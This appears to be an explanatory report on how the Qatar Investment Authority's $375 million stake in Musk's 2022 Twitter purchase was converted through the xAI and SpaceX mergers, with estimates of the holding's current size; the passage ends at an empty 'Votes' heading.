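# The Qatar Investment Authority's Twitter stake and its conversion into shares of XAI Holdings

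## How Qatar's sovereign wealth fund came to own part of Twitter

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2022, its subsidiary Qatar Holding LLC put $375 million into Elon Musk's purchase of the social network Twitter, which Musk later renamed X. In return, it received shares in the private company Musk had formed to make the purchase. Musk later combined that company with xAI, his artificial intelligence business, and then brought both into his rocket company SpaceX. Each deal converted Qatar's shares, and its Twitter investment became an interest in a developer of frontier AI, the most advanced AI available.

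### The fund and the state behind it

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of money that a government owns and invests, often abroad, so that income from a resource such as gas can continue after the resource runs out. Qatar set up the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) in 2005. In *Qatar Investment Authority*, a profile on the website of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, QIA describes itself as a financial investor that protects and grows the country's wealth for future generations. It also has duties at home, including providing cash when the Qatari economy needs steadying.

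The Government of Qatar owns all of QIA, which is the parent of Qatar Holding, according to Global Energy Monitor, a research group that traces who owns companies. Mohammed Saif Al-Sowaidi runs the fund as chief executive. Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al-Thani has been its chairman since March 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Qatar Investment Authority*. He took over from Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, who was Qatar's foreign minister while he chaired QIA at the time of the Twitter investment. Sheikh Mohammed has since become prime minister as well, and he has kept a public role in the fund's affairs. In a FARA filing (2026), a disclosure under the US law on agents of foreign governments, QIA credited the prime minister with announcing that its programme for backing venture capital funds would grow from $1 billion to $3 billion.

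Bloomberg, in *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025), put QIA's assets at $524 billion in September 2025, which is a fair working figure for 2026. $375 million is about 0.07% of that.

### The pledge of May 2022

On 25 April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter, then a listed company, for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The deal closed on 27 October 2022 and made Twitter a subsidiary of X Holdings I, Inc. (hereafter X Holdings), a private company called "Parent" in the 2022 filings.

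Musk first planned to raise most of the money himself. He pledged tens of billions of dollars' worth of his shares in the carmaker Tesla as security for loans, and promised about $21 billion more in equity, which is money that buys shares and that the company does not have to repay. Fortune (2022) reported that the plan alarmed some Tesla investors because nobody knew how much of the equity would come from selling Tesla stock, and Musk had already sold more than $8.5 billion of it. Money from outside investors reduced the amount he had to raise this way.

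The outside investors joined through equity commitment letters, which are signed promises to put a stated sum into the buyer's company in return for shares when the deal closes. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a Saudi investor who had owned Twitter shares for years, delivered one to X Holdings on 4 May 2022. His account of the letter appears on CapEdge, a website that republishes company filings. He promised to make his contribution at or immediately before the closing, subject to conditions. He and "certain other equity investors" were then to negotiate an investors' agreement, a share purchase agreement and other documents in good faith.

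An investors' agreement usually sets out a minority shareholder's rights, such as rights to information or limits on the sale of shares. The backers of May 2022 committed themselves before settling these rights. Qatar Holding's letter presumably followed the same pattern, with cash in place of Alwaleed's existing shares.

Musk disclosed the commitments on 5 May in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). News reports that day differed on whether Qatar Holding had already invested its $375 million, and this still causes confusion. Al-Monitor, in *Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, Dubai's Vy Capital help Elon Musk buy Twitter* (2022), wrote that the company "has invested" the money. The New Arab, in *Qatar fund contributes $375m to Elon Musk's Twitter buyout* (2022), wrote more accurately that it had "pledged" the sum, and described it as QIA's main investment subsidiary.

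Qatar's was the sixth-largest cash commitment in the ranking that Axios gave in *Elon Musk raises $7 billion in new funding for Twitter buyout* (2022). Ahead of it came:

- the trust of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, with $1 billion
- the venture capital firm Sequoia, with $800 million
- VyCapital of Dubai, with $700 million
- the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with $500 million
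- AH Capital Management, better known as Andreessen Horowitz, with $400 million

Axios also reported talk that Musk planned to take Twitter public again eventually, which suited investors whose clients would one day want their money back. QIA invests for the state, so it had less need to sell quickly.

The group's total is usually given as $7.1 billion, which appears to combine new cash with Prince Alwaleed's existing Twitter shares. The 18 cash commitments listed by Caproasia, a publication on Asian wealth management, add up to only about $5.24 billion. Alwaleed's 34,948,975 shares, valued at $54.20 each, add $1.89 billion, bringing the sum to $7.13 billion. Qatar contributed about 7% of the cash, or 5% of the combined total.

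### One payment in, one holding out

The pledge nearly fell through when Musk tried to abandon the purchase in July 2022. Twitter sued to enforce the contract, and in October he agreed to go ahead at the original price.

QIA reported in an amendment to its SEC filing that Qatar Holding paid $375 million to X Holdings on 27 October, immediately before the closing, and received common stock of that company. BNN Bloomberg (2022) gave the same account on 31 October in a survey of the new owners. X Holdings, the buyer, needed cash to pay Twitter's old shareholders. A second Musk company, X Holdings II, then merged into Twitter, and each share of Twitter common stock, apart from certain excluded shares, became a right to $54.20 in cash.

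QIA was also one of Twitter's old shareholders. Another subsidiary, QSMA1 LLC, held Twitter shares that traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Like other shareholders, QSMA1 received $54.20 for each share, which ended its interest in Twitter. On the same day, QIA bought into the private company through a different subsidiary. Only that $375 million investment carried over into xAI and SpaceX, so adding the QSMA1 shares to it would overstate what Qatar brought into those companies.

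Two other prominent shareholders instead rolled over their stakes, meaning they exchanged their old shares for shares in the buyer's company rather than cash. Prince Alwaleed could have taken $1.89 billion in cash for his stake. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, exchanged just over 18 million shares worth about $978 million. According to BNN Bloomberg, Dorsey had lamented that Wall Street "owned" Twitter and thought taking it private was the correct first step.

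| Investor | Before the closing | At the closing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIA, through QSMA1 LLC | Listed Twitter shares | Received $54.20 a share | Cash, no further interest |
| QIA, through Qatar Holding | A promise to pay | Paid $375 million | Common stock of X Holdings |
| Prince Alwaleed | 34.9 million Twitter shares | Rolled them over | Shares of X Holdings |
| Jack Dorsey | Just over 18 million Twitter shares | Rolled them over | Shares of X Holdings |

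A shareholder who sold at $54.20 and invested the proceeds in the buyer's company would have ended up with about the same stake as one who rolled over his shares. But the size of a rollover stake depends on the shareholder's old holding, whereas Qatar chose how much to invest. At the deal price, its $375 million was worth about 6.9 million old Twitter shares, roughly a fifth of what Alwaleed rolled over.

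### Why QIA had to report more than five percent

US securities law requires anyone who acquires beneficial ownership of more than five percent of a listed company's voting shares to report it, generally on Schedule 13D. The beneficial owner is whoever can vote or sell the shares, even if they are registered in another name. In a notice about its lawsuit against Musk, *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026), the SEC alleges that he and his trust failed to report on time after the trust passed five percent of Twitter.

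Under the same law, investors who agree to act together may form a "group", and the group counts as the owner of everything its members hold. So although QIA reported as a beneficial owner of more than five percent of the listed company, it did not necessarily own five percent, or some 38 million shares, by itself.

Prince Alwaleed described his own case in a form he filed with the SEC on 18 May 2022. He held about 4.6% of Twitter, which is below the 5% threshold. But because he had given Musk a commitment letter, the law might treat the two men as a group holding 108,064,013 shares, or 14.1%. Alwaleed denied that any such group existed but reported the figure anyway. Without Alwaleed's shares, the total leaves about 73.1 million for Musk, or 9.6% of the company. Anyone in a group with Musk would therefore have passed 5%, however few shares they held themselves.

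Qatar Holding had made Musk the same kind of promise while QSMA1 held listed shares, which is very probably why QIA had to file a Schedule 13D. The filing is therefore poor evidence that Qatar held a large stake in Twitter before Musk bought it.

Qatar Investment Authority's *Form SC 13D* (2022) has a filing date of 16 May 2022 on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, but QIA gave the date as 4 May in its later amendment. The EDGAR date is the better one to use for the filing because it comes from the SEC's own record of receipt. The event that created the duty to file probably took place on 4 May, since Alwaleed entered that day as the event date on his form and delivered his letter the same day. A 4 May event also fits the filing deadline. The rules then allowed ten days for a Schedule 13D, and because the tenth day after 4 May was a Saturday, the deadline moved to Monday 16 May.

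### The name on the shareholder list

After Twitter left the stock market, its owners no longer had to identify themselves in public securities filings. A full list of them came out only because former employees sued the company for arbitration fees, and the court's rules required the defendants to disclose who had a financial interest in the case. The company at first stated only that X Holdings owned X Corp. and that no publicly held corporation owned 10% or more of either. When the employees pressed for names, X Corp. supplied them under seal in its *Respondents' Supplemental Rule 7.1 Corporate Disclosure Statement*, dated 9 June 2023.

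Technology journalist Jacob Silverman asked the court to unseal the document and won in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Intervene and Unseal Corporate Disclosure Statement* (2024) made the list public. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyers represented Silverman, recounts the case in *Tech journalist, represented by RCFP attorneys, forces disclosure of X Corp.'s investors*. Judge Susan Illston found that X had offered "little more than conjecture" to justify keeping the names secret. X appealed, and in August 2025 the appeals court dismissed the case because the list had already spread across the internet.

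Neither QIA nor Qatar Holding appears on the list that Pringle (2024) reprinted in *Elon Musk was just forced to reveal who really owns X*. The likely Qatari entry is Q Tetris Holding LLC, whose directors appear to belong to the Qatari government. The different name doesn't rule this out, because several backers seem to have held their shares through companies other than the ones that signed in May 2022. VyCapital has no entry, but VYC25 Limited does, and Brookfield appears as Brookfield Project X L.P. NBC News noted in *Investors in Elon Musk's X acquisition revealed in court documents* that a handful of the original 18 backers were missing altogether. X Corp. gave only the names of the shareholders, not who was behind them, so the link between Q Tetris and the $375 million remains an inference, though a strong one.

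In the same document, X Corp. told the court that by June 2023 X Holdings I, Inc. had merged into a successor, X Holdings Corp. The investors in X Holdings I, including Qatar, which had bought its stock in October 2022, were now shareholders of X Holdings Corp.

The list does not give the size of anyone's stake. The company's earlier assurance about 10% holders covered only publicly held corporations, so it is of little help with Qatar's state fund. Bloomberg (2024), citing previous disclosures, reported that as of the October before the list came out, Musk owned 75% of X's parent company and no other backer held more than 10%.

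## How the Twitter shares were exchanged for XAI Holdings shares, and then for SpaceX shares

On 28 March 2025, Musk announced in a post on X that his AI company, xAI, had bought the social network. He had founded xAI two years earlier, and its main product was the chatbot Grok. xAI paid entirely in shares, so X's investors received stock in a new parent company. The parent was called XAI Holdings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025).

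### The exchange of March 2025

SpaceX disclosed the legal steps only in 2026, when it was preparing to list on the stock market and had to describe the companies it had absorbed. The notes to the accounts in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus, set out the terms. On 28 March 2025, XAI Holdings acquired both X Holdings and X.AI Corp., the original AI business. Shareholders of X.AI Corp. received one XAI Holdings share for each of their shares. Shareholders of X Holdings received 2.776 XAI Holdings shares of the same class for each common share, rounded down to a whole number. Qatar had paid $375 million for common stock, so the 2.776 rate applied to its holding.

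Musk announced that the exchange valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). The debt was subtracted because lenders have a claim on a company ahead of its shareholders. The $33 billion left for X's owners was 29.2% of the two companies' combined value of $113 billion.

An exchange ratio turns such values into a rate per share:

*Exchange ratio = (value of X Holdings ÷ number of its shares) ÷ (value of xAI ÷ number of its shares)*

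A ratio of 2.776 means that the deal valued one X Holdings share at 2.776 times one xAI share. X Holdings was still worth less than xAI in total because it had far fewer shares.

According to the prospectus, xAI sold 277.1 million preferred shares at $21.65 each in late 2024, in a funding round that reportedly valued it at $50 billion. Dividing $50 billion by $21.65 gives about 2.31 billion xAI shares. At a valuation of $80 billion, each would have been worth about $34.60, which implies a price of about $96 per X Holdings share and a total of roughly 343 million X Holdings shares. These estimates assume that the $50 billion valuation covered every xAI share and that xAI issued few more before the merger.

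The ratio alone is not enough to calculate the size of Qatar's holding, because nobody has published how many X Holdings shares it owned. Qatar's original shares had also already been exchanged once, in the merger that turned X Holdings I into X Holdings Corp., and the terms of that exchange are private.

### The xAI shares that X already owned

X's investors had an interest in xAI before the merger. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said in November 2023 that they would own 25% of xAI. He did not make clear whether they would hold the shares themselves or benefit through X's holding. Teslarati, a website that covers Musk's companies, relayed a November 2024 Financial Times report that Musk had given the backers of the Twitter purchase a 25% stake, wording that suggests they held it directly.

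The accounts in the prospectus show otherwise. xAI had issued 1,000 million shares of Series A, its first series of preferred stock, but SpaceX counts only 750 million as outstanding because X held the rest. The merger terms also excluded from the exchange any X.AI Corp. preferred shares held by X or its subsidiaries. So X owned 250 million xAI shares, and investors such as Qatar had an interest in them only through X. Those 250 million shares were exactly a quarter of Series A, which is probably where Musk's 25% came from.

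X held the xAI shares, so the $33 billion already included them, and adding a separate xAI stake to Qatar's holding would count them twice. If Qatar had held xAI shares directly, its X Holdings shares would have converted at 2.776 and its xAI shares at one for one, and the $33 billion would have covered only the social network.

The portion of the $33 billion that came from X's xAI shares depends on dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. In *All in the Family*, an analysis for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, Davis (2025) put X's stake at about 12% of xAI by the time of the merger. That stake would be worth $9.6 billion, leaving $23.4 billion for the rest of X. Based on share counts that SpaceX published later, X held 250 million of an estimated 2.31 billion xAI shares, or 10.8%, worth about $8.7 billion. On either figure, xAI shares made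 up more than a quarter of the price of X.

This also makes the 29%, which is calculated from Musk's stated values, less certain. If his $80 billion for xAI included the xAI shares that X held, the $113 billion total includes their value twice. The combined company would then have been worth about $104 billion, and X's investors would have owned nearly 32% of it. Musk did not explain which shares he had counted, so the 29% may be a little low.

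### Who set the price

Because Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, SpaceX's accountants treated the merger as a reorganisation within one group. They combined the two businesses at their existing book values, so the accounts contain no new estimate of what X was worth.

The two companies also shared advisers. Morgan Stanley was the only bank on the deal and acted for both, according to *Elon Musk hands Morgan Stanley earnings boost with X debt sale* (Levitt, 2025). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists Musk, xAI and X together as its clients in its announcement, *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025). Morgan Stanley had also advised Musk on the Twitter purchase and led the lending for it. Davis thought it unlikely that the bank had issued a fairness opinion, a formal statement that a price is fair to shareholders. He could not establish whether either board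 had set up a committee of independent directors.

The main objection to the merger is that $33 billion was too much for X. Fidelity, a fund manager that owned shares in both companies, has to publish values for the private holdings in its funds. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 Fidelity's figures implied X had lost 72% of its value since Musk bought it. Sherwood News calculated from Fidelity's estimate that X was worth $9.4 billion that September. Musk's price six months later was three and a half times as high. Had the merger used $9.4 billion for X and $80 billion for xAI, X's investors would have received 10.5% of the combined company. Investors who owned xAI shares but no X shares received a smaller percentage of the combined company than they would have at those values.

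Part of the increase came from X's 250 million xAI shares. In the funding round before the one in late 2024, xAI had sold shares at $11.97, a price at which X's stake would have been worth about $3 billion. At the merger the stake was worth about $8.7 billion. That is a rise of less than $6 billion, out of a total increase of almost $24 billion, so most of the increase must have come from the social network.

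The best evidence for the defence is that investors had just paid a similar price. X raised close to $1 billion in new equity that month at a valuation in line with the 2022 purchase, according to Fortune (2025). Outlook Business' *Musk's xAI Buys X at $33 Billion Valuation* put that valuation at about $32 billion. The two accounts agree, because adding $12 billion of debt gives the $44 billion that Musk paid for Twitter. But Musk reportedly took part in the fundraising, and it covered only about 3% of the company, so it is weak evidence for the price of the rest.

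X's results gave mixed support for the $45 billion valuation. Davis cites Bloomberg's figures for 2024, which put revenue at about $2.9 billion, down from Twitter's $5.1 billion in 2021. Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation rose from $818 million to $1.2 billion, though only after heavy adjustments. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Reuters it was no coincidence that the valuation was $1 billion above the 2022 purchase price.

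xAI did get something for its shares. It gained outright ownership of the posts on which it trained Grok, and a large audience for its products. Executives at both companies also believed that a combined business would find it easier to raise money, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Maginative's *Musk Combines xAI and X in Mega Merger Valued Over $110 Billion*.

The deal was good for X's investors at almost any plausible value of X. They exchanged part of a social network that had lost much of its advertising for part of an AI company whose price was rising fast. Bloomberg Law's article on the deal was titled *Musk’s XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025). As a shareholder of X Holdings, Qatar stood to gain from a high price for X.

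### Whether Qatar could have objected

Musk did not ask investors to approve the merger, according to an xAI investor quoted in Bensinger's Reuters report, *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. He told them that the two companies had been working closely together and that the merger would tie X more deeply to Grok. He could have won a vote without their support.

X Holdings and xAI were Nevada corporations, and Nevada law generally lets shareholders who oppose a merger demand the fair value of their shares in cash. But investors in private companies often give up that right in advance, and Qatar's agreement with X Holdings is not public. By the summer of 2025, Davis knew of no lawsuit from shareholders of either company. He suggested that the shareholders might all have signed agreements to support the deal.

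Investors may also have had little reason to oppose the merger. Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and VyCapital held shares in both companies, and an investor with the same percentage of each loses nothing if one is overvalued relative to the other. Prince Alwaleed said that he had requested the merger and expected his investments in the two companies to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion after it. Qatar is not known to have objected.

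### From XAI Holdings to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired XAI Holdings on 2 February 2026, again by exchanging shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and XAI Holdings at $250 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), which pieced together the deal's structure from news reports and Nevada company filings. SpaceX appears to have formed a temporary subsidiary and merged it into XAI Holdings, converting XAI Holdings stock into a right to SpaceX shares. A second merger probably then moved XAI Holdings into a new limited liability company owned by SpaceX. This would have kept xAI's debts separate from SpaceX and helped the exchange qualify as tax-free.

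Each XAI Holdings share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, with fractions rounded up. Eligible staff could take $75.46 in cash for each share instead, but outside investors such as Qatar could not. If 0.1433 of a SpaceX share was also worth $75.46, a whole one was worth about $527 in the deal.

Many of the doubts about the first merger also apply to this one. Musk controlled both companies, and TaxProf Blog noted that the valuations came without fairness opinions and that the companies had not consulted all their investors. XAI Holdings was the weaker business by ordinary measures. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX. Its shareholders still received about a fifth of the combined group, going by the stated values. Investors who had come in through Twitter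 had now twice exchanged their shares for part of a stronger company.

On 4 May 2026 SpaceX split each of its common shares into five. The split reduced the value of each share to a fifth, left every shareholder's percentage unchanged, and raised the exchange ratio from 0.1433 to 0.7165. Applying the original ratio to a share price from after the split would understate a holding's value by four-fifths.

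The table follows 1,000 shares of X Holdings through all three steps.

| Date | Event | Rate | Shares held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | X Merger | 2.776 XAI Holdings shares for each X Holdings share | 2,776 of XAI Holdings |
| 2 February 2026 | xAI Merger | 0.1433 SpaceX share for each XAI Holdings share | 398 of SpaceX |
| 4 May 2026 | Stock split | Five SpaceX shares for each one | 1,990 of SpaceX |

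Without the rounding, one X Holdings share became 1.989 SpaceX shares. The estimated 343 million X Holdings shares would have become about 680 million SpaceX shares, worth about $92 billion at the price SpaceX set for its listing. A month earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026) reported that the stake of X's investors as a whole was worth roughly $100 billion, which is close enough to give some support to the share count.

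### The listing and the limits on selling

SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 under the symbol SPCX. The company sold more than 555 million shares to the public at $135 each, raising about $75 billion. The stock opened at $150 (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Jumps in First Trades Following Record $75 Billion IPO*, 2026) and closed its first day at $160.95 (Michigan Public, 2026). Existing shareholders did not exchange their shares again, but what had begun as an investment in Twitter now had a public market price for the first time since October 2022.

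They could not sell at that price right away. Every share that existed before the offering was under a lock-up, which temporarily barred investors from selling their shares, pledging them as security or hedging against a fall in their price. An investor could still move shares to an affiliated company that accepted the same limits, so QIA could have transferred its holding from one subsidiary to another.

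The standard lock-up lasted 180 days and released the shares in stages:

- 20% after SpaceX reported its results for the second quarter of 2026
- 7% on each of five dates between 70 and 135 days after the prospectus
- 28% after the third-quarter results
- the remaining 17% after 180 days

A further 10% would have been released early if the share price had stayed at least 30% above $135 for long enough, but it did not, according to Carter (2026) in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*. The October release freed about 1.3 billion shares, and the stock fell about 9% that day. Up to 797.6 million more will be released after the market closes on 8 December 2026. The share price has fallen from a record close of $211.39 on 16 June, when the lock-up still covered all the old shares, to $132.01 on 4 December.

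Several shareholders agreed to a longer lock-up for some of their shares. They can sell the first 20% of those shares after SpaceX reports its results for the last quarter of 2026, and the last of them only after it reports its results for the second quarter of 2027. SpaceX does not name these shareholders. Qatar could have sold up to 83% of its shares by the end of October if they were on the standard schedule, but it cannot have sold any on the market yet if they were on the longer one.

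## How large the stake is

Qatar's Twitter stake had probably become about 7.6 million SpaceX shares by the time of the listing. That is roughly 0.06% of the company, worth about $1 billion at the share price on 4 December 2026. These figures are estimates, because neither QIA nor SpaceX has published the size of the converted holding and no press report appears to have given it. The only amount on record is the $375 million that Qatar Holding paid in October 2022.

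### What the prospectus rules out

SpaceX had to name every investor it knew owned more than 5% of any class of its voting stock. Its *S-1/A* of 3 June 2026, a later version of the prospectus, lists only Musk as such an investor. Five percent of the Class A shares, which outside investors hold, was about 347 million shares, worth almost $47 billion at the listing price. QIA could therefore have held 40 times the estimate without having to be named.

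Even as a ceiling, the list is weaker than it looks, because it omits Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet held about 551 million SpaceX shares, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Is Everywhere* (2026). That is well over 5% of Class A.

QIA's filings on other companies are slightly better evidence. PortfolioSavvy's *Significant Ownership of Qatar Investment Authority* lists the fund's filings on large US holdings, including 17% of Global Business Travel Group and 5.5% of the power company Vistra. QIA reported those stakes, so it would probably also have reported its SpaceX stake if that had passed 5% after the listing.

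### From dollars to a percentage

Nobody has published Qatar's share count, so any estimate of its stake has to start from the $375 million it invested. If every buyer in 2022 paid the same price per share, Qatar's percentage of X Holdings was that amount divided by the total equity invested in the purchase.

That total can be worked out from the return. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law valued the Twitter backers' SpaceX stake at roughly $100 billion and put their gain at nearly 200%. The stake was therefore worth almost three times its cost, which was a little over $33 billion. If the total was $33.5 billion, Qatar held 1.12% of X Holdings.

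A cruder method gives a similar answer. Subtracting $12 billion of debt, the amount X still owed in 2025, from the $44 billion purchase price leaves $32 billion of equity, of which Qatar's share would be 1.17%.

The terms on which X Holdings I became X Holdings Corp. are private, which is another reason to use a percentage. Qatar's percentage stayed the same at any exchange rate, as long as all shareholders received the same terms.

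### The estimate at each stage

The March 2025 merger valued X Holdings at $33 billion, so Qatar's 1.12% stake was worth about $370 million, roughly what it had invested two and a half years earlier. At the values Musk stated, X's investors received 29.2% of XAI Holdings, which gave Qatar about 0.33% of the combined company.

A rough estimate of the stake's value at the second merger is 0.33% of the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for XAI Holdings. That is about $820 million, or 0.065% of a combined group valued at $1.25 trillion. The estimate assumes that XAI Holdings issued no new shares in the ten months between the two mergers, but it was raising billions of dollars during that time.

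Valuing the stake per share avoids that assumption, because dilution reduces a holder's percentage but not the number of shares held. X Holdings had an estimated 343 million shares at the merger, so a 1.12% stake was 3.84 million shares. Qatar would have received 2.776 XAI Holdings shares for each of these, or about 10.7 million. Those were worth about $800 million at $75.46 per share, the cash price SpaceX offered eligible staff in February 2026. They converted into about 7.6 million SpaceX shares at the split-adjusted rate of 0.7165.

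The two methods agree because the quick one has two errors that nearly cancel. XAI Holdings had about 3.0 billion shares after the X Merger and about 3.3 billion by February 2026, so ignoring the new shares overstates Qatar's stake by about a tenth. The 29.2% figure probably understates the stake by nearly as much, since it seems to double-count the xAI shares that X owned.

| Date | Basis of the value | Estimated value | Estimated part of the company |
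|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Cash paid | $375 million (documented) | 1.12% of X Holdings |
| March 2025 | $33 billion for X Holdings | $370 million | 0.33% of XAI Holdings |
| February 2026 | $75.46 per XAI Holdings share | $800 million | 0.065% of SpaceX |
| June 2026, at the listing | $135 per SpaceX share | $1.03 billion | 0.058% of SpaceX |
| 30 June 2026 | About $171 per share | $1.31 billion | 0.058% of SpaceX |
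| 4 December 2026 | $132.01 per share | $1.01 billion | 0.058%, if QIA has sold nothing |

Bloomberg Law's figures provide a partial check. A return of nearly 200% on $375 million would make the holding worth about $1.1 billion in May 2026, a month before the listing. That is close to its value at the listing price. On these numbers, Qatar effectively paid about $49 for each SpaceX share it received.

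The listing diluted existing shareholders only slightly. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 new shares, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The banks that ran the sale then used their full option to buy another 83,333,333, as SpaceX announced later that month. These sales raised the number of shares from about 12.54 billion to 13.17 billion and reduced Qatar's stake from 0.061% to 0.058%.

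Both totals include about 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets. A billion of them depend on, among other things, SpaceX establishing a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Without the restricted shares, Qatar's stake would be about 0.064% of the company.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

Any new shares X issued before March 2025 would make the true holding smaller. If Qatar took no part in X's fundraising that month, its percentage stake fell by about 3% in relative terms, which would reduce the final count to about 7.4 million SpaceX shares. Stock awards to X's staff would lower the count further, by an undisclosed amount.

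An error in the equity total could instead make this estimate too low. If the 2022 buyers put in $32 billion rather than $33.5 billion, Qatar's percentage stake was larger and it would now hold about 8 million shares.

The count of 343 million X Holdings shares is less certain because it depends on an estimate of how many shares xAI had by March 2025. The estimate of Qatar's holding rises or falls in proportion to that number.

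The largest uncertainty is whether QIA still has the shares. It could have sold some privately before the listing. If the standard lock-up applied, it could also have sold most of them on the market by the end of October, leaving as few as 1.3 million of the original 7.6 million. There is no report of a sale, but QIA would have had no general duty to announce one of this size.

Unless Qatar had special terms, its $375 million of Twitter equity became a holding worth around $1 billion. None of the likely errors in the conversion would raise that to $5 billion. Bloomberg put QIA's assets at $580 billion in June 2026, so the holding makes up about 0.17% of the fund.

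### What else QIA bought

QIA also bought shares in xAI directly, and these may now be worth more than the shares converted from its Twitter stake. Press reports list QIA as an investor in three xAI funding rounds but don't give the amount it invested in any of them.

Fortune (2026) names QIA among the investors in the earliest of these rounds, the Series C of December 2024. If SpaceX converted preferred shares at the same rate as common shares, the Series C price of $21.65 works out to about $30 per SpaceX share, compared with $49 through Twitter. About $230 million invested in Series C would then have produced as many SpaceX shares as QIA's $375 million of Twitter equity did.

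In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that QIA had joined a $10 billion funding round that valued xAI at $200 billion. QIA then joined the $20 billion Series E round in January 2026, according to StartupScene's *Qatar Investment Authority & UAE's MGX Join xAI’s $20B Series E Round*.

It is unclear whether the September money was a separate round or an early part of Series E. The share counts suggest it was part of Series E, though they are too rough to be conclusive. XAI Holdings seems to have added about 300 million shares between the two mergers, and selling all of them at $75.46 would have raised less than $23 billion. That is enough for Series E but not for another $10 billion as well. The two reports may therefore describe some of the same money, in which case adding up QIA's purchases from both would count it twice.

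Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state-owned investors, estimated that QIA put $4 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025 (The Star, *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion*, 2026). This sets a loose upper limit on QIA's investment in xAI that year. QIA had also committed about $1 billion to a data centre venture with Blue Owl and joined a funding round for Anthropic, another AI developer. If Global SWF counted the Blue Owl money in full, less than $3 billion was left for xAI. Series C came before 2025, and some or all of the Series E money may have come after it.

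QIA may also have bought SpaceX shares in the listing. Two days before trading began, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who thought the fund was likely to make "a significant commitment". EnterpriseAM, a business news service, then overstated this report by saying that QIA had made a big order.

An order would not show how many shares QIA received. EnterpriseAM reported that institutions had asked for about twice as many shares as were available to them, so many must have received fewer than they asked for. No report of an allotment to QIA has appeared. If QIA had received $1 billion of stock at $135 a share, it would have gained 7.4 million shares, almost as many as it is estimated to have from its Twitter stake.

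ProPublica found records connecting Qatar with SpaceX through private investment funds. Those interests do not come from the Twitter purchase, and nothing suggests that they should be counted in QIA's total.

### Why a quarterly report would not settle it

Investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares generally have to disclose them on a quarterly form, the 13F, within 45 days of the quarter's end (Fortune, *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk’s SpaceX*, 2026). Private companies' shares are exempt, so SpaceX holdings first appeared in the reports for 30 June 2026.

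Several sovereign wealth funds' stakes became public that way. *主权基金集中现身SpaceX股东名单 持仓规模首次曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Caixin, reported that Norway's fund held about 7.3 million SpaceX shares worth $1.24 billion. By chance, that holding is close in size to the estimate for Qatar's Twitter shares.

No such report from QIA is known for June or September 2026, or for any earlier quarter, although one filed under a subsidiary's name would be easy to miss. Small US holdings do not explain the absence, since QIA's Vistra shares alone were worth about $3.7 billion. An outside firm that makes investment decisions for QIA would report the shares under its own name, and the SEC can allow a manager to keep some holdings confidential. Either could explain the missing report, but there is no evidence that QIA used either for its SpaceX shares.

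Public shareholder rankings do not help establish the stake's size. SentiSense's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Class A Common Stock (SPCX) Ownership* counted 1,718 institutions that reported SpaceX shares for June, and the fifth largest had about 172 million. A holder with 7.6 million would rank far below that. HoldingsIntel's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* covers September but counts only 397 institutions, so its data are probably incomplete.

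If QIA did file, it would report the total number of its Class A shares and their value at the end of the quarter. It would not have to report when it bought the shares or what it paid. By the time of the listing, shares that began as Twitter equity were the same security as those from xAI's funding rounds and those sold to the public at $135.

The China Securities Journal article *最高10年100倍回报，谁重仓了SpaceX？* (2026) warned that, in the June reports generally, a fund's first SpaceX entry could combine old private investments, shares allotted in the listing, later purchases on the market and stock received in exchange for xAI shares.

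If QIA held a total of 20 million shares, for example, 7.6 million could have come from Twitter and the rest from xAI, or QIA could have sold all its Twitter shares and bought others. A total well below 7.6 million would be more informative, because it would mean either that QIA had sold shares or that the estimate was too high.

Only QIA's records, or SpaceX's register of shareholders before the listing, could show which of QIA's shares came from its Twitter stake. Zawya reported that Prince Alwaleed's investment company, Kingdom Holding, has published its percentage of SpaceX, but Kingdom Holding is listed on the Saudi stock exchange and has shareholders to inform, while QIA is owned solely by the Qatari state.

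## What influence the shares give Qatar

Qatar's converted Twitter shares carry about 0.012% of the votes in SpaceX and no seat on its board. Any influence over xAI would have to come from what Qatar learns as an investor, or from the money it could still supply.

### Votes

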